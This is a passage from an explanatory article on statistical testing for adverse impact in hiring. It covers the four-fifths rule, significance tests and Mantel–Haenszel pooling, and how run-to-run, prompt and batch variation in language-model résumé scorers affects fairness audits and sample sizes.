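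The employer can learn very little from the 60 applicants in the first row. Women's true pass rate could be little more than a third of men's, or it could be higher than men's. In the second row there is probably a real gap, but the true ratio could still be above 0.8. In the third row the ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but the *z*-test is significant. The interval shows that the gap is almost certainly real and almost certainly smaller than one-fifth, the rule's threshold.

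### Two or three standard deviations

Courts often express significance in standard deviations, which are the units of *z*. The practice comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about grand jury selection in a Texas county whose population was 79.1% Mexican American. Over 11 years, the county had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688. If each summons is an independent draw from the population, the standard deviation of the count is √[*np*(1 − *p*)], which is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The shortfall was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court observed in a footnote that, with samples this large, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

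The Court applied the same measure to hiring a few months later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). A suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. If the labor market included the city, 15.4% of its teachers were Black, and the shortfall in Black hires was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the share was 5.7%, and the shortfall was less than two. Nobody could tell from these statistics which labor market was the right one, and the Court sent the case back for findings on that.

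Many disparities are much closer to the threshold than the one in *Castaneda*. In *Boykins v. Maggio* (1983), a federal appeals court calculated that 192 randomly chosen jurors would have included about 27 Black jurors. There were 17, a difference of two standard deviations. Chance produces a difference of at least two standard deviations about 5% of the time and one of at least three about 0.3% of the time, so "two or three" standard deviations covers a wide range of standards. Courts have also used percentages directly. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) list 10%, 5% and 1% as conventional thresholds, and note that courts follow no fixed rule and weigh the size of the gap as well as its significance.

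The *Castaneda* formula compares a count with a known population share. An employer that scores applicants with software normally has two groups of applicants, and both groups' selection rates vary by chance, so the *z*-test or Fisher's test is the better choice.

### Too few applicants, and too many

A result that isn't significant may mean only that the pool was small. Suppose an employer wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is real. With groups of equal size, the number of applicants it needs in each is roughly

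*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

where *p* is now the average of the two true rates. To detect a gap between 50% and 40%, the employer needs about 390 applicants in each group. For a gap between 10% and 8% it needs about 3,200, although the true impact ratio is 0.80 in both cases. With only 100 applicants in each group, the test would detect the gap between 50% and 40% less than a third of the time.

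The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), a set of official answers about the Guidelines, explains that when an employer selects few people, a significance test will often fail to confirm even a large real difference. The agencies that wrote the Guidelines therefore relied mainly on the ratio, which they considered practical and easy to use, and reserved significance tests for employers that select large numbers of people.

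In very large pools, by contrast, even small gaps can be statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates near 50%, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points is significant, though the impact ratio is about 0.97. Raghavan and Kim point out that a significant result can be as much a sign of a large sample as of discrimination, because real data nearly always contain small, idiosyncratic differences. A national employer that screens every application with the same software could easily accumulate pools of this size, and its significance tests would flag gaps that a small firm using the same software could never detect.

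### False alarms

With small pools, the four-fifths rule can flag a large gap that a significance test can't, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and both groups have a true pass rate of 50%. The lower observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 11% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, as it might be for a popular job, this happens more than half the time.

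Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated how often the rule would flag groups with equal true selection rates and how often it would miss groups with unequal ones. Both error rates were high in many situations, and Greenberg concluded that the rule would miss many cases of real discrimination and flag a substantial fraction of fair procedures. Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated exact probabilities of the same two errors for employers that select a predetermined number of people.

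Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated a more realistic procedure in which applicants had to pass two stages. They drew majority and minority applicants from populations with identical scores, so every flag was a false alarm. The pools contained 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants. When 24 of 200 applicants (12%) were from the minority and the employer selected 10% or 30% of the pool, the rule gave a false alarm in 10% to 35% of simulations. With so few minority applicants, one or two decisions could move the ratio across the four-fifths threshold.

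Testing each violation of the rule for significance eliminated many of the false alarms. According to Kaye's *Improving Legal Statistics*, the statisticians Paul Meier, Jerome Sacks and Sandy Zabell had similarly argued that applicants can establish the first step of a claim with a gap that is both significant at the 5% level and large enough to violate the four-fifths rule. Of the three pools in the table above, only the one with 100 men and 100 women meets both conditions.

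Requiring both conditions protects employers from chance findings, but it brings back the problem of low power. Suppose 176 majority applicants have a true selection rate of 30% and 24 minority applicants have a true rate of 15%. A *z*-test would detect the difference only about three times in ten. Such an employer learns more by combining several rounds of hiring for the same job, provided it has not changed the scorer between rounds. The agencies treated a persistently lower selection rate as adverse impact even if each round was too small to be conclusive.

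The agencies' 1979 answers also contain a simpler safeguard. In their example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher. The agencies considered it generally inappropriate to demand validation when one different decision would reverse the result. This check would remove some of the false alarms that Roth and colleagues found.

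Roth and colleagues also simulated procedures with the group differences that earlier research had found. A cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. Some of those violations would be due to chance and the rest to group differences in scores, and the ratio cannot distinguish between them.

### The effect of the cut-off

An employer can also change the impact ratio by moving the cut-off, without changing the scorer. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, and the groups' averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, so the two curves overlap almost completely. The table shows the selection rates at four cut-offs, and the *z* for 500 applicants in each group selected at those rates.

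| Higher group's selection rate | Lower group's selection rate | Impact ratio | *z* with 500 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 78.8% | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 50.0% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The ratio falls steadily as the employer becomes more selective, dropping below 0.8 when the higher group's selection rate is about 36%. So the same scores satisfy the rule in a lenient first screen and violate it when a recruiter interviews only the top tenth. The *z*-test, by contrast, gives its strongest result at cut-offs near the middle of the range and almost entirely misses the gap at the strictest cut-off, where the ratio is lowest.

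Raghavan and Kim doubt that the ratio ranks disparities in the right order. In their example, one employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, while another hires 90% and 73%. The first violates the rule with a ratio of 0.75, and the second satisfies it with 0.81. Yet if 1,000 Black applicants apply to each, hiring them at the white rate would mean five more Black hires at the first employer and 170 more at the second.

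Counting failures instead of passes reverses the pattern. At the most lenient cut-off in the table, members of the lower group fail 1.34 times as often as members of the higher group. At a selection rate of 15.9%, they fail only 1.05 times as often. Watkins and colleagues note that the two ratios are different measures and that the choice between them matters. The agencies' 1979 answers give an example in which an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, and this disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The impact ratio is 90/96, or 0.94, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact.

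In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), over 99% of white police officers and cadets and over 98% of Black officers and cadets passed a hair drug test. A federal appeals court found that this gap of about one percentage point was enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim because it was statistically significant.

An employer that looks only at ratios could exploit the effect of the cut-off by passing most candidates at the first stage, reporting a ratio of 0.94, and giving the scores to recruiters who then interview from the top of the list. The audit would be accurate for the screen but would miss the stage at which the scores did the most harm. Raghavan and Kim also warn that a threshold does not describe a process in which recruiters work through a ranking or treat the score as one factor among several. The difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations,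 stays at 0.2 wherever the employer puts the cut-off. It would make sense to report this difference along with the impact ratio at each cut-off the employer might use.

### The best of several groups

The calculations so far have compared two groups, but the Guidelines compare every racial or ethnic group with the one with the highest selection rate. In the agencies' illustration, the selection rates are 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indians. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule flags only the result for American Indians.

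When the groups are small, the highest and lowest selection rates are likely to be partly luck. Suppose six groups of 50 applicants each have a true selection rate of 50%. The standard deviation of each observed rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. The lowest of the six rates will typically be about 41% and the highest about 59%, so the expected ratio is about 0.70. A fair scorer would violate the four-fifths rule for at least one group more than 80% of the time. With only two groups, the expected ratio would be about 0.85.

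Significance tests have the same problem if an analyst picks the highest and lowest groups and tests them as though they were the only two. With six groups of equal size and no true differences, that comparison will be significant at the 5% level more than a third of the time. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about average scores, that with no true disparity, the spread across six groups is about 2.25 times the typical difference between two. A chi-squared test of all six groups at once keeps the false-alarm rate near 5%. If that test is significant, the analyst can compare pairs of groups, using a stricter threshold for each pair.

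Larger groups reduce the problem. Greenberg calculated, for up to ten groups, how many applicants each group needs to keep the expected spread from chance alone within the four-fifths limit. By a similar calculation, six groups would need about 130 applicants each if their true selection rate were 50%, and about 1,200 each if it were 10%.

Under the 1979 answers, the agencies compare men with women, and each racial or ethnic group with the others, but don't require comparisons of subgroups such as Black women and white men. They reasoned that a procedure without adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have adverse impact on a combination of the two. The EEOC's 2023 guidance is broader and uses Asian women as an example of a combination that Title VII protects. Checking combinations can reveal a disparity that doesn't appear in separate totals for race and sex, but it also creates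 more small groups, any of which may have a low selection rate by chance.

### When pooling jobs hides a disparity

An employer can get a larger sample by combining several jobs, but the result may be misleading. Suppose applicants from groups A and B apply for two jobs.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 90 of 300 (30%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | 0.73 |
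| Both jobs | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 202 of 400 (50.5%) | 1.19 |

Group B has the lower pass rate for each job, and the rule flags both jobs. In the pooled figures, B has the higher rate because most of its members applied for the job with the higher pass rate. The pooled impact ratio for group A is 0.84, so the rule flags nothing. The significance test is more misleading, because its *z* of 2.3 would lead an analyst who looked only at the pooled figures to conclude that the scorer disadvantages group A.

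Pooling can also create a disparity where none exists. Suppose both groups have selection rates of 80% for the first job and 30% for the second. If 300 of the 400 applicants in group A apply for the first job but only 100 of the 400 in group B do, the pooled ratio for group B is 0.63.

The Mantel–Haenszel test, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for medical research, compares applicants within each job, then combines the results. For each job, it compares the number of B applicants who passed with the number who would have passed if B had received a proportionate share of that job's passes. In job 1, 260 of 400 applicants passed and three-quarters of the applicants were from group B, so B's proportionate share was 195. In fact, 180 B applicants passed, a shortfall of 15. In job 2, B's share was 28 and 22 passed, a shortfall of 6, so the total shortfall is 21.

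To judge whether 21 is a lot, the test adds up a variance for each job:

*n*<sub>A</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> × *m* × (*N* − *m*) / [*N*²(*N* − 1)]

where *N* is the number of applicants for the job and *m* is the number who passed. The variances are 17.1 and 15.2. Their sum is 32.3 and its square root is 5.7, so the shortfall of 21 is 3.7 standard deviations, a result that chance would produce about 0.02% of the time. A matching formula for the combined impact ratio gives 0.75, in line with the two separate jobs. The test can also find a pattern that no single job would prove, since the gap in job 2 has a *z* of only 1.5 by itself.

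The Mantel–Haenszel test works best when the gaps run in the same direction. In the earlier example of two recruiters whose prompts favored opposite sexes, the *z* for each prompt is above 2, but the gaps nearly cancel and the Mantel–Haenszel result is only 0.4 standard deviations. An employer should look at the separate results before trusting the combined one, or test whether the gaps differ between jobs.

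The agencies' 1979 answers address part of this problem. They allow an employer to check one test across many jobs together if it administers and uses the test in the same way for all of them, but they still call for a job-by-job check of the overall selection process. In the table, the employer passed 65% of applicants for the first job and 28% for the second, so it wasn't using the scorer in the same way for both jobs, even if the same scorer produced every score.

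### How far the criticism goes

Watkins and colleagues object mainly to how researchers on algorithmic fairness have used the rule. They say these researchers took the ratio out of employment law and began to use "disparate impact" as the name of a metric. One widely used definition, by their account, finds disparate impact whenever a minority group's rate is 80% or less of the majority's rate. The Guidelines instead compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, which need not be the majority. Suppose the majority has a selection rate of 50%, a second group has 65% and a third has 42%. The third group's ratio is 0.84 compared with the majority but only 0.65 compared with the highest group. The majority's own ratio is 0.77 under the Guidelines, but the redefined measure misses this because it only compares other groups with the majority.

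Software toolkits then added the redefined ratio, so developers with no background in employment law could compute it in one line of code. Watkins and colleagues argue that this led people to mistake a screening device for a legal finding, although a court must also settle other questions, such as which population to compare. In response, at least one toolkit's user guide warns about misuse of the four-fifths rule (Fairlearn, *Common fairness metrics*).

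Raghavan and Kim are more concerned about how developers use the tests. They say developers often check a new model for gaps between groups, remove the data that contribute to any gap, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. A model that selects people at random would also pass, since none of these tests measures whether the selections are any good. A developer could also change the result by adding well-qualified applicants from the group with the lower rate to the test data, or by using a dataset so small that few gaps reach significance. Even an honest developer can't certify a model for every employer, because a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with applicants in Atlanta. If the product searches a database and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so the developer has to decide whom to count in the denominator of the selection rate.

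One can reply to these criticisms that the agencies never offered the rule as a definition of discrimination. In 1979 they wrote that it was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, and they denied that it tolerated 20% discrimination.

Describing the rule as a way to direct attention is a good answer to the complaint that it doesn't define disparate impact, and Watkins and colleagues would agree with much of that answer. It is a weaker answer to the work of Greenberg and of Roth and colleagues. Some false alarms are acceptable if they are easy to check, but under the Guidelines a flag can lead to a validity study. A miss can't be corrected if nobody looks further. Roth and colleagues trace the threshold to an advisory committee on testing, which suggested it because statistical tests might be too difficult for many of the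 people enforcing the rules. That concern was reasonable in the 1970s, but software that scores thousands of applications can also compute a confidence interval.

Raghavan and Kim still want courts to compare selection rates as a first step. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so nobody can check after the fact whether the scorer was equally accurate for every group. Selection rates can be calculated from all applicants, and they don't depend on supervisors' ratings, which may be biased in the same direction as the scorer. If a developer has performance data before deployment, Raghavan and Kim recommend also checking whether a given score predicts the same performance in each group and whether the scores are more accurate for some groups than for others.

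In defending the rule, the agencies assumed that someone would follow up on a violation. Federal agencies did so in 1979, but the EEOC no longer pursues charges that rest only on disparate impact. A vendor that calculates a ratio of 0.83 and advertises its product as compliant is using the rule as a pass mark, which the agencies said it was not, and the errors in the ratio become errors in the vendor's claim.

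## What changes when the scorer is random and depends on its prompt

The usual significance tests date from when most scorers gave each application one score. A language model's result for the same applicant can change with the run or the prompt, and a small probability model shows when the tests still work despite this.

Let *p<sub>i</sub>*(*c*) be the probability that applicant *i* passes under configuration *c*. This probability is always 0 or 1 for a written test with an answer key, but it might be 0.6 for a borderline applicant scored by a language model. A group's true selection rate, *P*(*c*), is the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(*c*) over everyone in the group who might apply, and the true impact ratio compares the groups' true rates. The employer normally sees only a sample of these people and scores each once.

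### One run, one applicant at a time

Pick an applicant at random, score the application once, and record 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The variance of that outcome has two parts:

Var(outcome) = Var(*p<sub>i</sub>*) + E[*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)]

The first part of the variance, E[*p<sub>i</sub>*²] − *P*², comes from differences between people. The second, *P* − E[*p<sub>i</sub>*²], comes from randomness in the run. They add up to *P*(1 − *P*), however the variance is split between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same split for models answering test questions.

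Suppose one scorer always passes the same half of the applicants and always fails the rest, and another flips a coin for each person. Under both, a randomly chosen applicant has a 50% chance of passing, and the variance of the pass/fail result is 0.25. The *z*-test uses only the selection rates and the numbers of applicants, so it keeps its stated false-alarm rate with either scorer, as long as the software scores each applicant separately. An employer therefore doesn't need a special test for a single run of a random scorer. But the employer can't tell from a single run which of the two scorers it has, and the difference matters a great deal to the applicants.

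### Scoring the same people again

An auditor can easily run the same résumés through the model ten times, but that doesn't produce ten times as many applicants. Take a group of 500 with a true rate of 50%, in which a fifth of the applicants are coin-flips (*p<sub>i</sub>* = 0.5) and the rest get the same result every time. Luck contributes 0.05 of the variance of 0.25, and differences between people contribute the other 0.20. If the auditor averages *R* runs on the same *n* people, the variance of the group's selection rate is

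[Var(*p<sub>i</sub>*) + E[*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)]/*R*] / *n*

With ten runs for each of a group's 500 applicants, the variance of the group's selection rate is 0.205/500. An analyst who treated the 5,000 outcomes as 5,000 separate applicants would use 0.25/5,000, which is 8.2 times too small. If the analyst did this for both groups, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about half the time.

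The ten runs give about as much information as a single run on 610 applicants, and no number of runs would give more than a single run on 625. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measures this kind of limit for models that write code. Differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in their scores, depending on the model. In the example, differences between applicants account for 80%.

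If more applicants are available, an auditor should score new people before scoring anyone twice. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the general trade-off, in which more items reduce the variance from differences between items and more repeats reduce the noise from individual calls. Here, scoring 5,000 people once each gives about an eighth of the variance of scoring 500 people ten times each, with the same 5,000 calls.

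Rerunning the scorer on the same applicants measures something different from scoring new ones. *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, and each has its own margin of error. In hiring, the corresponding quantities are the average result for this year's pool and the result for the people who might apply.

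Suppose the true selection rates are 50% for men and 42% for women, a ratio of 0.84, and 500 of each apply. About 24% of fresh samples of this size would give a ratio below 0.8. Suppose instead that the screen is rerun on a single pool whose ratio would average 0.84 over many runs. If a fifth of each group have a 50% chance of passing on each run and the rest always get the same result, only about 6% of reruns would give a ratio below 0.8. An employer that saw about 94 satisfactory ratios in 100 reruns might feel safe, but next year's applicants would still have about a one-in-four chance of producing a ratio below 0.8. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) advises treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

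### Candidates who share a prompt

So far the model has scored each applicant separately. When it ranks a batch, the outcomes depend on one another. If the employer advances the top five of 25, an applicant who moves into the top five pushes another out. Even without a fixed number of places, the model's answer about one applicant can depend on the other résumés in the batch and on the answers it has already written.

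Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured this dependence on tasks other than hiring. They had five small open models judge the same 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. One model marked a student's answer correct when it graded the answer alone, but only partly correct in two of three random batches. On short-answer grading and on judging harmful comments, reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, or 6% to 15% for somewhat larger models. It changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions about star ratings, where the right answer was usually clear. Overall accuracy barely moved, so an employer that checked only accuracy would miss changes like these.

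If a candidate passes with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* across all possible batches, the probability that they get different decisions in two independently drawn batches is 2*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). For a candidate who would pass half the time, this probability is 50%.

Even a clearly weaker candidate can affect a hiring choice between two others. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two equally balanced candidates, such as a nurse with three years' experience in one skill and six in another, and a nurse with the reverse. They then added a third candidate who was slightly worse than one of the two in both skills. This made the model more likely to choose the candidate who was better than the newcomer in both skills, for all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and five of six with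 GPT-4. The two models are old, but the experiment shows how one person's application can change another's result. Valkanova and Yordanov note that applicants could exploit this by submitting a second, inferior résumé.

The makeup of each batch affects how much the dependence distorts a significance test. Suppose the employer fills each batch of 25 with only men or only women, perhaps because the applications came from different recruiting events. If the true pass rate varies between batches with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 50%, the variance of each group's selection rate is nearly twice what the *z*-test assumes. The test then gives false alarms about 16% of the time instead of 5%. Later analysis can't fully correct this, because no batch contains both men and women.

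An auditor can allow for dependence between outcomes in the same batch by assigning applicants to batches at random and comparing men and women within each batch. The auditor counts the women who passed, shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" within each batch without changing who passed, and counts the women who passed again. Several thousand shuffles show how often chance alone gives a result at least as extreme as the real one. If *b* of *B* shuffles give such a result, the *p*-value is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *B*). The test is valid however the outcomes in a batch depend on one another, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the outcomes.

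Morla and colleagues prove that this kind of test is exact when the auditor shuffles labels within sets of matched profiles. The same reasoning applies to batches if the labels in each batch are interchangeable when there is no disparity. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), an early study of discrimination in online advertising, also shuffled treatments only within blocks, and *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) requires the same restriction whenever a study has known blocks such as sites or families. The Mantel–Haenszel test, stratified by batch instead of by job, is a quicker approximation.

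A comparison within batches can miss a disparity that comes from how the employer groups applicants. If late applicants go into stricter batches and women are more likely than men to apply late, women will pass less often overall even if the model treats both sexes alike in every batch. The auditor should therefore report the overall ratio too.

Candidates' order and labels also need to be random. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about 0.09 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was about 0.05, though the data could not establish that the position effect was larger. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) describes a related problem, in which a model favors certain identifiers, such as "A", regardless of which candidate has them.

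Reordering a batch and taking a majority vote removes only part of a decision's dependence on the rest of the batch. Xie and Alanwar found that votes over nine orders left 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches, because each item still had the same neighbors. Even a majority vote over 15 entirely different batches differed from the decision on the item alone 8.4% to 17.8% of the time. An employer that screens in batches therefore can't rely on an audit that scores applicants individually. Xie and Alanwar recommend scoring ambiguous items individually from the start, and keeping the shared instructions in memory to avoid most of the extra cost.

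### A new prompt can move a whole group

Random variation between runs averages out across a large group if the software scores applicants separately. The effect of a prompt change doesn't average out in the same way, because every applicant gets the new wording. If the new prompt favors unbroken employment, the pass probability falls for everyone with a career break, and women may have more breaks than men.

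Suppose the employer's first prompt has true rates of 50% for men and 42% for women, as before, and a second prompt has 50% and 38%. The true ratios are 0.84 and 0.76, on either side of the 0.8 threshold. With 500 applicants in each group, a sample would put the ratio on the wrong side of the threshold about 24% of the time for either prompt. With 5,000 in each group, this would happen only about 1% of the time. But a larger sample doesn't reduce the difference between the prompts, so even a very large audit of the first can't show whether the second passes.

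Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tested. Changing the prompt does not always change group differences, and they found no effect of rewording on racial differences in their own hiring experiment. In an early comparison of the raw figures, the reworded prompts seemed to lower the scores of applications with Black names by 0.32 points relative to those with white names, but the two groups had received different applications in that part of the experiment. When they compared the same applications, the effect was about 0.01 points. An auditor who compares prompts should therefore run all of them on the same people.

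### Adding up the sources of error

Suppose the auditor scores the same *n* applicants in each group with *K* prompts, runs each prompt *R* times, and averages the results. If the software scores applicants separately, the variance of the impact ratio on a logarithmic scale is roughly

Var(ln ratio) ≈ *A* + *B*/*K* + *C*/(*KR*)

*A*, the applicant part, is Var(*p<sub>i</sub>*)/(*nP*²) summed over the two groups, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is now the applicant's average probability across prompts. *C*, the rerun part, is E[*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)]/(*nP*²), also summed over the two groups. Both shrink as *n* grows. *B*, the prompt part, is the variance of the true log ratio across prompts, and it doesn't depend on *n*. Prompts also change individual applicants' probabilities without changing their group's average. This adds a smaller term, which the formula leaves out and which shrinks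 as the numbers of applicants and prompts grow.

The formula adapts Messing's equation for average test scores, which divides each source of variance by the number of times the design samples it. With 500 applicants per group, true rates of 50% and 42%, and a fifth of applicants equally likely to pass or fail, *A* is about 0.0038 and *C* about 0.0010. If the prompts with ratios of 0.84 and 0.76 are typical of what the employer's recruiters write, *B* is about 0.0050. The table gives the typical error in the ratio, which is the square root of the total variance, as a percentage.

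| Applicants per group | Prompts | Runs of each prompt | Model calls | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.9% |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 9.4% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 7.4% |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 6.6% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 3.0% |

The three designs in the middle use the same number of calls. Using ten prompts reduces the error the most, while reruns barely reduce it. With one prompt, the error can't fall below about 7.1%, even with an unlimited number of applicants.

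An auditor who ignores variation between prompts will be most overconfident with the largest samples. In one of Messing's tests, models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 they contained the correct average only 78% of the time. The larger sample had narrowed the intervals around the result for one arbitrary judge and prompt.

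The prompt part can be small. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judging model accounted for 43.8%. An employer usually knows which model it uses, so reporting each model's ratio separately makes more sense than averaging over models the employer doesn't use. Similarly, an employer that uses a single prompt for every applicant can omit *B* from its audit, as long as nobody applies the result to another prompt.

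The formula also applies when an employer tries several prompts and reports only the best ratio. With the figures above and ten prompts whose ratios average 0.80, the highest observed ratio would average about 0.90. Most of that improvement would be real, since the best-scoring prompt's true ratio would average about 0.88. The employer has found a less discriminatory alternative if it then uses that prompt and the prompt identifies good employees as well as the others do. Reporting 0.90 is misleading, however, if recruiters keep using all ten prompts.

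### Noise makes the ratio look better

Random error in an audit makes the observed ratio scatter around the true one. Random error in the scores themselves changes the true ratio, and usually moves it closer to 1. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derive the reason for psychological tests. Noise leaves the average difference between two groups unchanged but widens the spread of scores within each group. A gap measured in standard deviations therefore shrinks by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variance that stays the same when the same person is scored again:

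observed gap = true gap × √reliability

Suppose two groups' noise-free scores follow normal curves whose averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations. The cut-off is at the higher group's average, so half of that group passes.

| Share of score variance that is noise | Observed gap | Lower group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 34.5% | 0.69 |
| Half | 0.28 | 38.9% | 0.78 |
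| Two-thirds | 0.23 | 40.9% | 0.82 |
| All | 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 |

When two-thirds of the variance is noise, the scorer no longer fails the four-fifths rule, even though the model's average assessment of each group hasn't changed. The scorer in the last row selects candidates at random.

Because of the noise, more members of the lower-scoring group pass. The ratio reports that outcome correctly, but it conceals how differently the model rates the two groups on average. An employer may discover this difference when it tries to make its scores more consistent. If half the variance is noise and the employer starts averaging four runs per applicant, the noise falls to a fifth of the variance and the ratio drops from 0.78 to about 0.72. A vendor could also improve its ratio by raising the temperature, but this would make its selections worse.

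An auditor should therefore report the reliability of the scores next to the impact ratio. But high reliability isn't evidence that the scores are right. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays, most of them three times each. Averaging repeated calls made a model's scores stable, but not as accurate as those of a second trained human grader.

### A sampling plan

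An auditor should first compute the impact ratio for each job and stage from the scores behind the employer's actual decisions, because those scores affected people. Rerunning the scorer can show what else might have happened, but it can't replace the original results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) likewise calls for analyzing each position separately when one vendor's algorithm serves many hiring processes, and it corrects for the number of tests.

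The auditor then needs a pilot to estimate the three parts of the variance. A reasonable pilot might run 100 past applicants from each group through five or more of the prompts that recruiters use, at least twice per prompt. With only one run per prompt, the auditor can't separate the prompt's effect from random variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) had one run per prompt, so it could give only an upper limit on the prompt's share of the variance.

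The pilot's prompts should be ones recruiters might really use. In one of Messing's tests, a prompt failed to tell the model to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many responses. Messing excluded that prompt because it didn't ask for the same kind of answer. Including it would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. If a recruiter had screened real applicants with such a prompt, an auditor would have to include it or, better, report it separately as a fault.

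After estimating the three parts, the auditor can calculate how large the full audit must be. Suppose the target is a typical error of 4% and the pilot gives the figures used in the table of designs. The audit would need about 1,800 applicants per group with ten prompts, or about 3,300 with five. With three prompts, no number of applicants would be enough, because the prompt part alone would exceed the target. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses the same procedure, which it calls "pilot, then solve," to choose the number of runs. Estimates from the first ten runs correctly predicted the reliability of longer series in every comparison on two of its datasets and in 22 of 24 on a third. Ten runs are easier to obtain than ten realistic prompts, though, and a pilot with two or three prompts will give only a very rough estimate of *B*.

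If the employer scores applicants in batches, the audit should use the same batch size, with random membership and order. It should also test whether the analysis can detect a planted disparity. The auditor can secretly subtract a few points from one group's scores, run the analysis, and check that the gap appears. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of medical cases. Their analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

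The employer should repeat the audit after any change to the model version, prompt, rubric, cut-off, sampling settings or batch size. Running the old and new configurations on the same saved applications is most efficient, because differences between applicants then largely cancel. With 500 applicants per group, a change in the true ratio from 0.84 to 0.76 is about one standard error if each configuration scores a different sample, but about two if both score the same people and the change affects few other decisions. Further reruns help more in this comparison than in a one-time audit, because random variation between runs makes up most of the remaining error. In one of Wang's examples, with 164 programming questions, pairing results by question and averaging over reruns reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

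All five model updates that Sunkavalli examined changed how harshly the models graded, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If an update lowers everyone's scores equally and the employer keeps the same cut-off, the screen becomes more selective and the ratio falls. In the earlier example of two groups 0.2 standard deviations apart, if the cut-off starts at the higher group's average, lowering all scores by half a standard deviation would reduce the ratio from 0.84 to 0.78.

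Between full audits, an employer can rescore a small fixed set of applications every month or so, in case the provider changes the model without notice. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts in harshness, and detecting the smallest shift took about 100. A set that small can't measure a change in the impact ratio, but it can show when a full retest is due. The employer should save its scores as well as its prompts, because it may lose access to the old model. One model in Sunkavalli's study graded the Portuguese essays, but its provider withdrew it before it could grade the English ones.

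## Name-swap experiments on résumé screening

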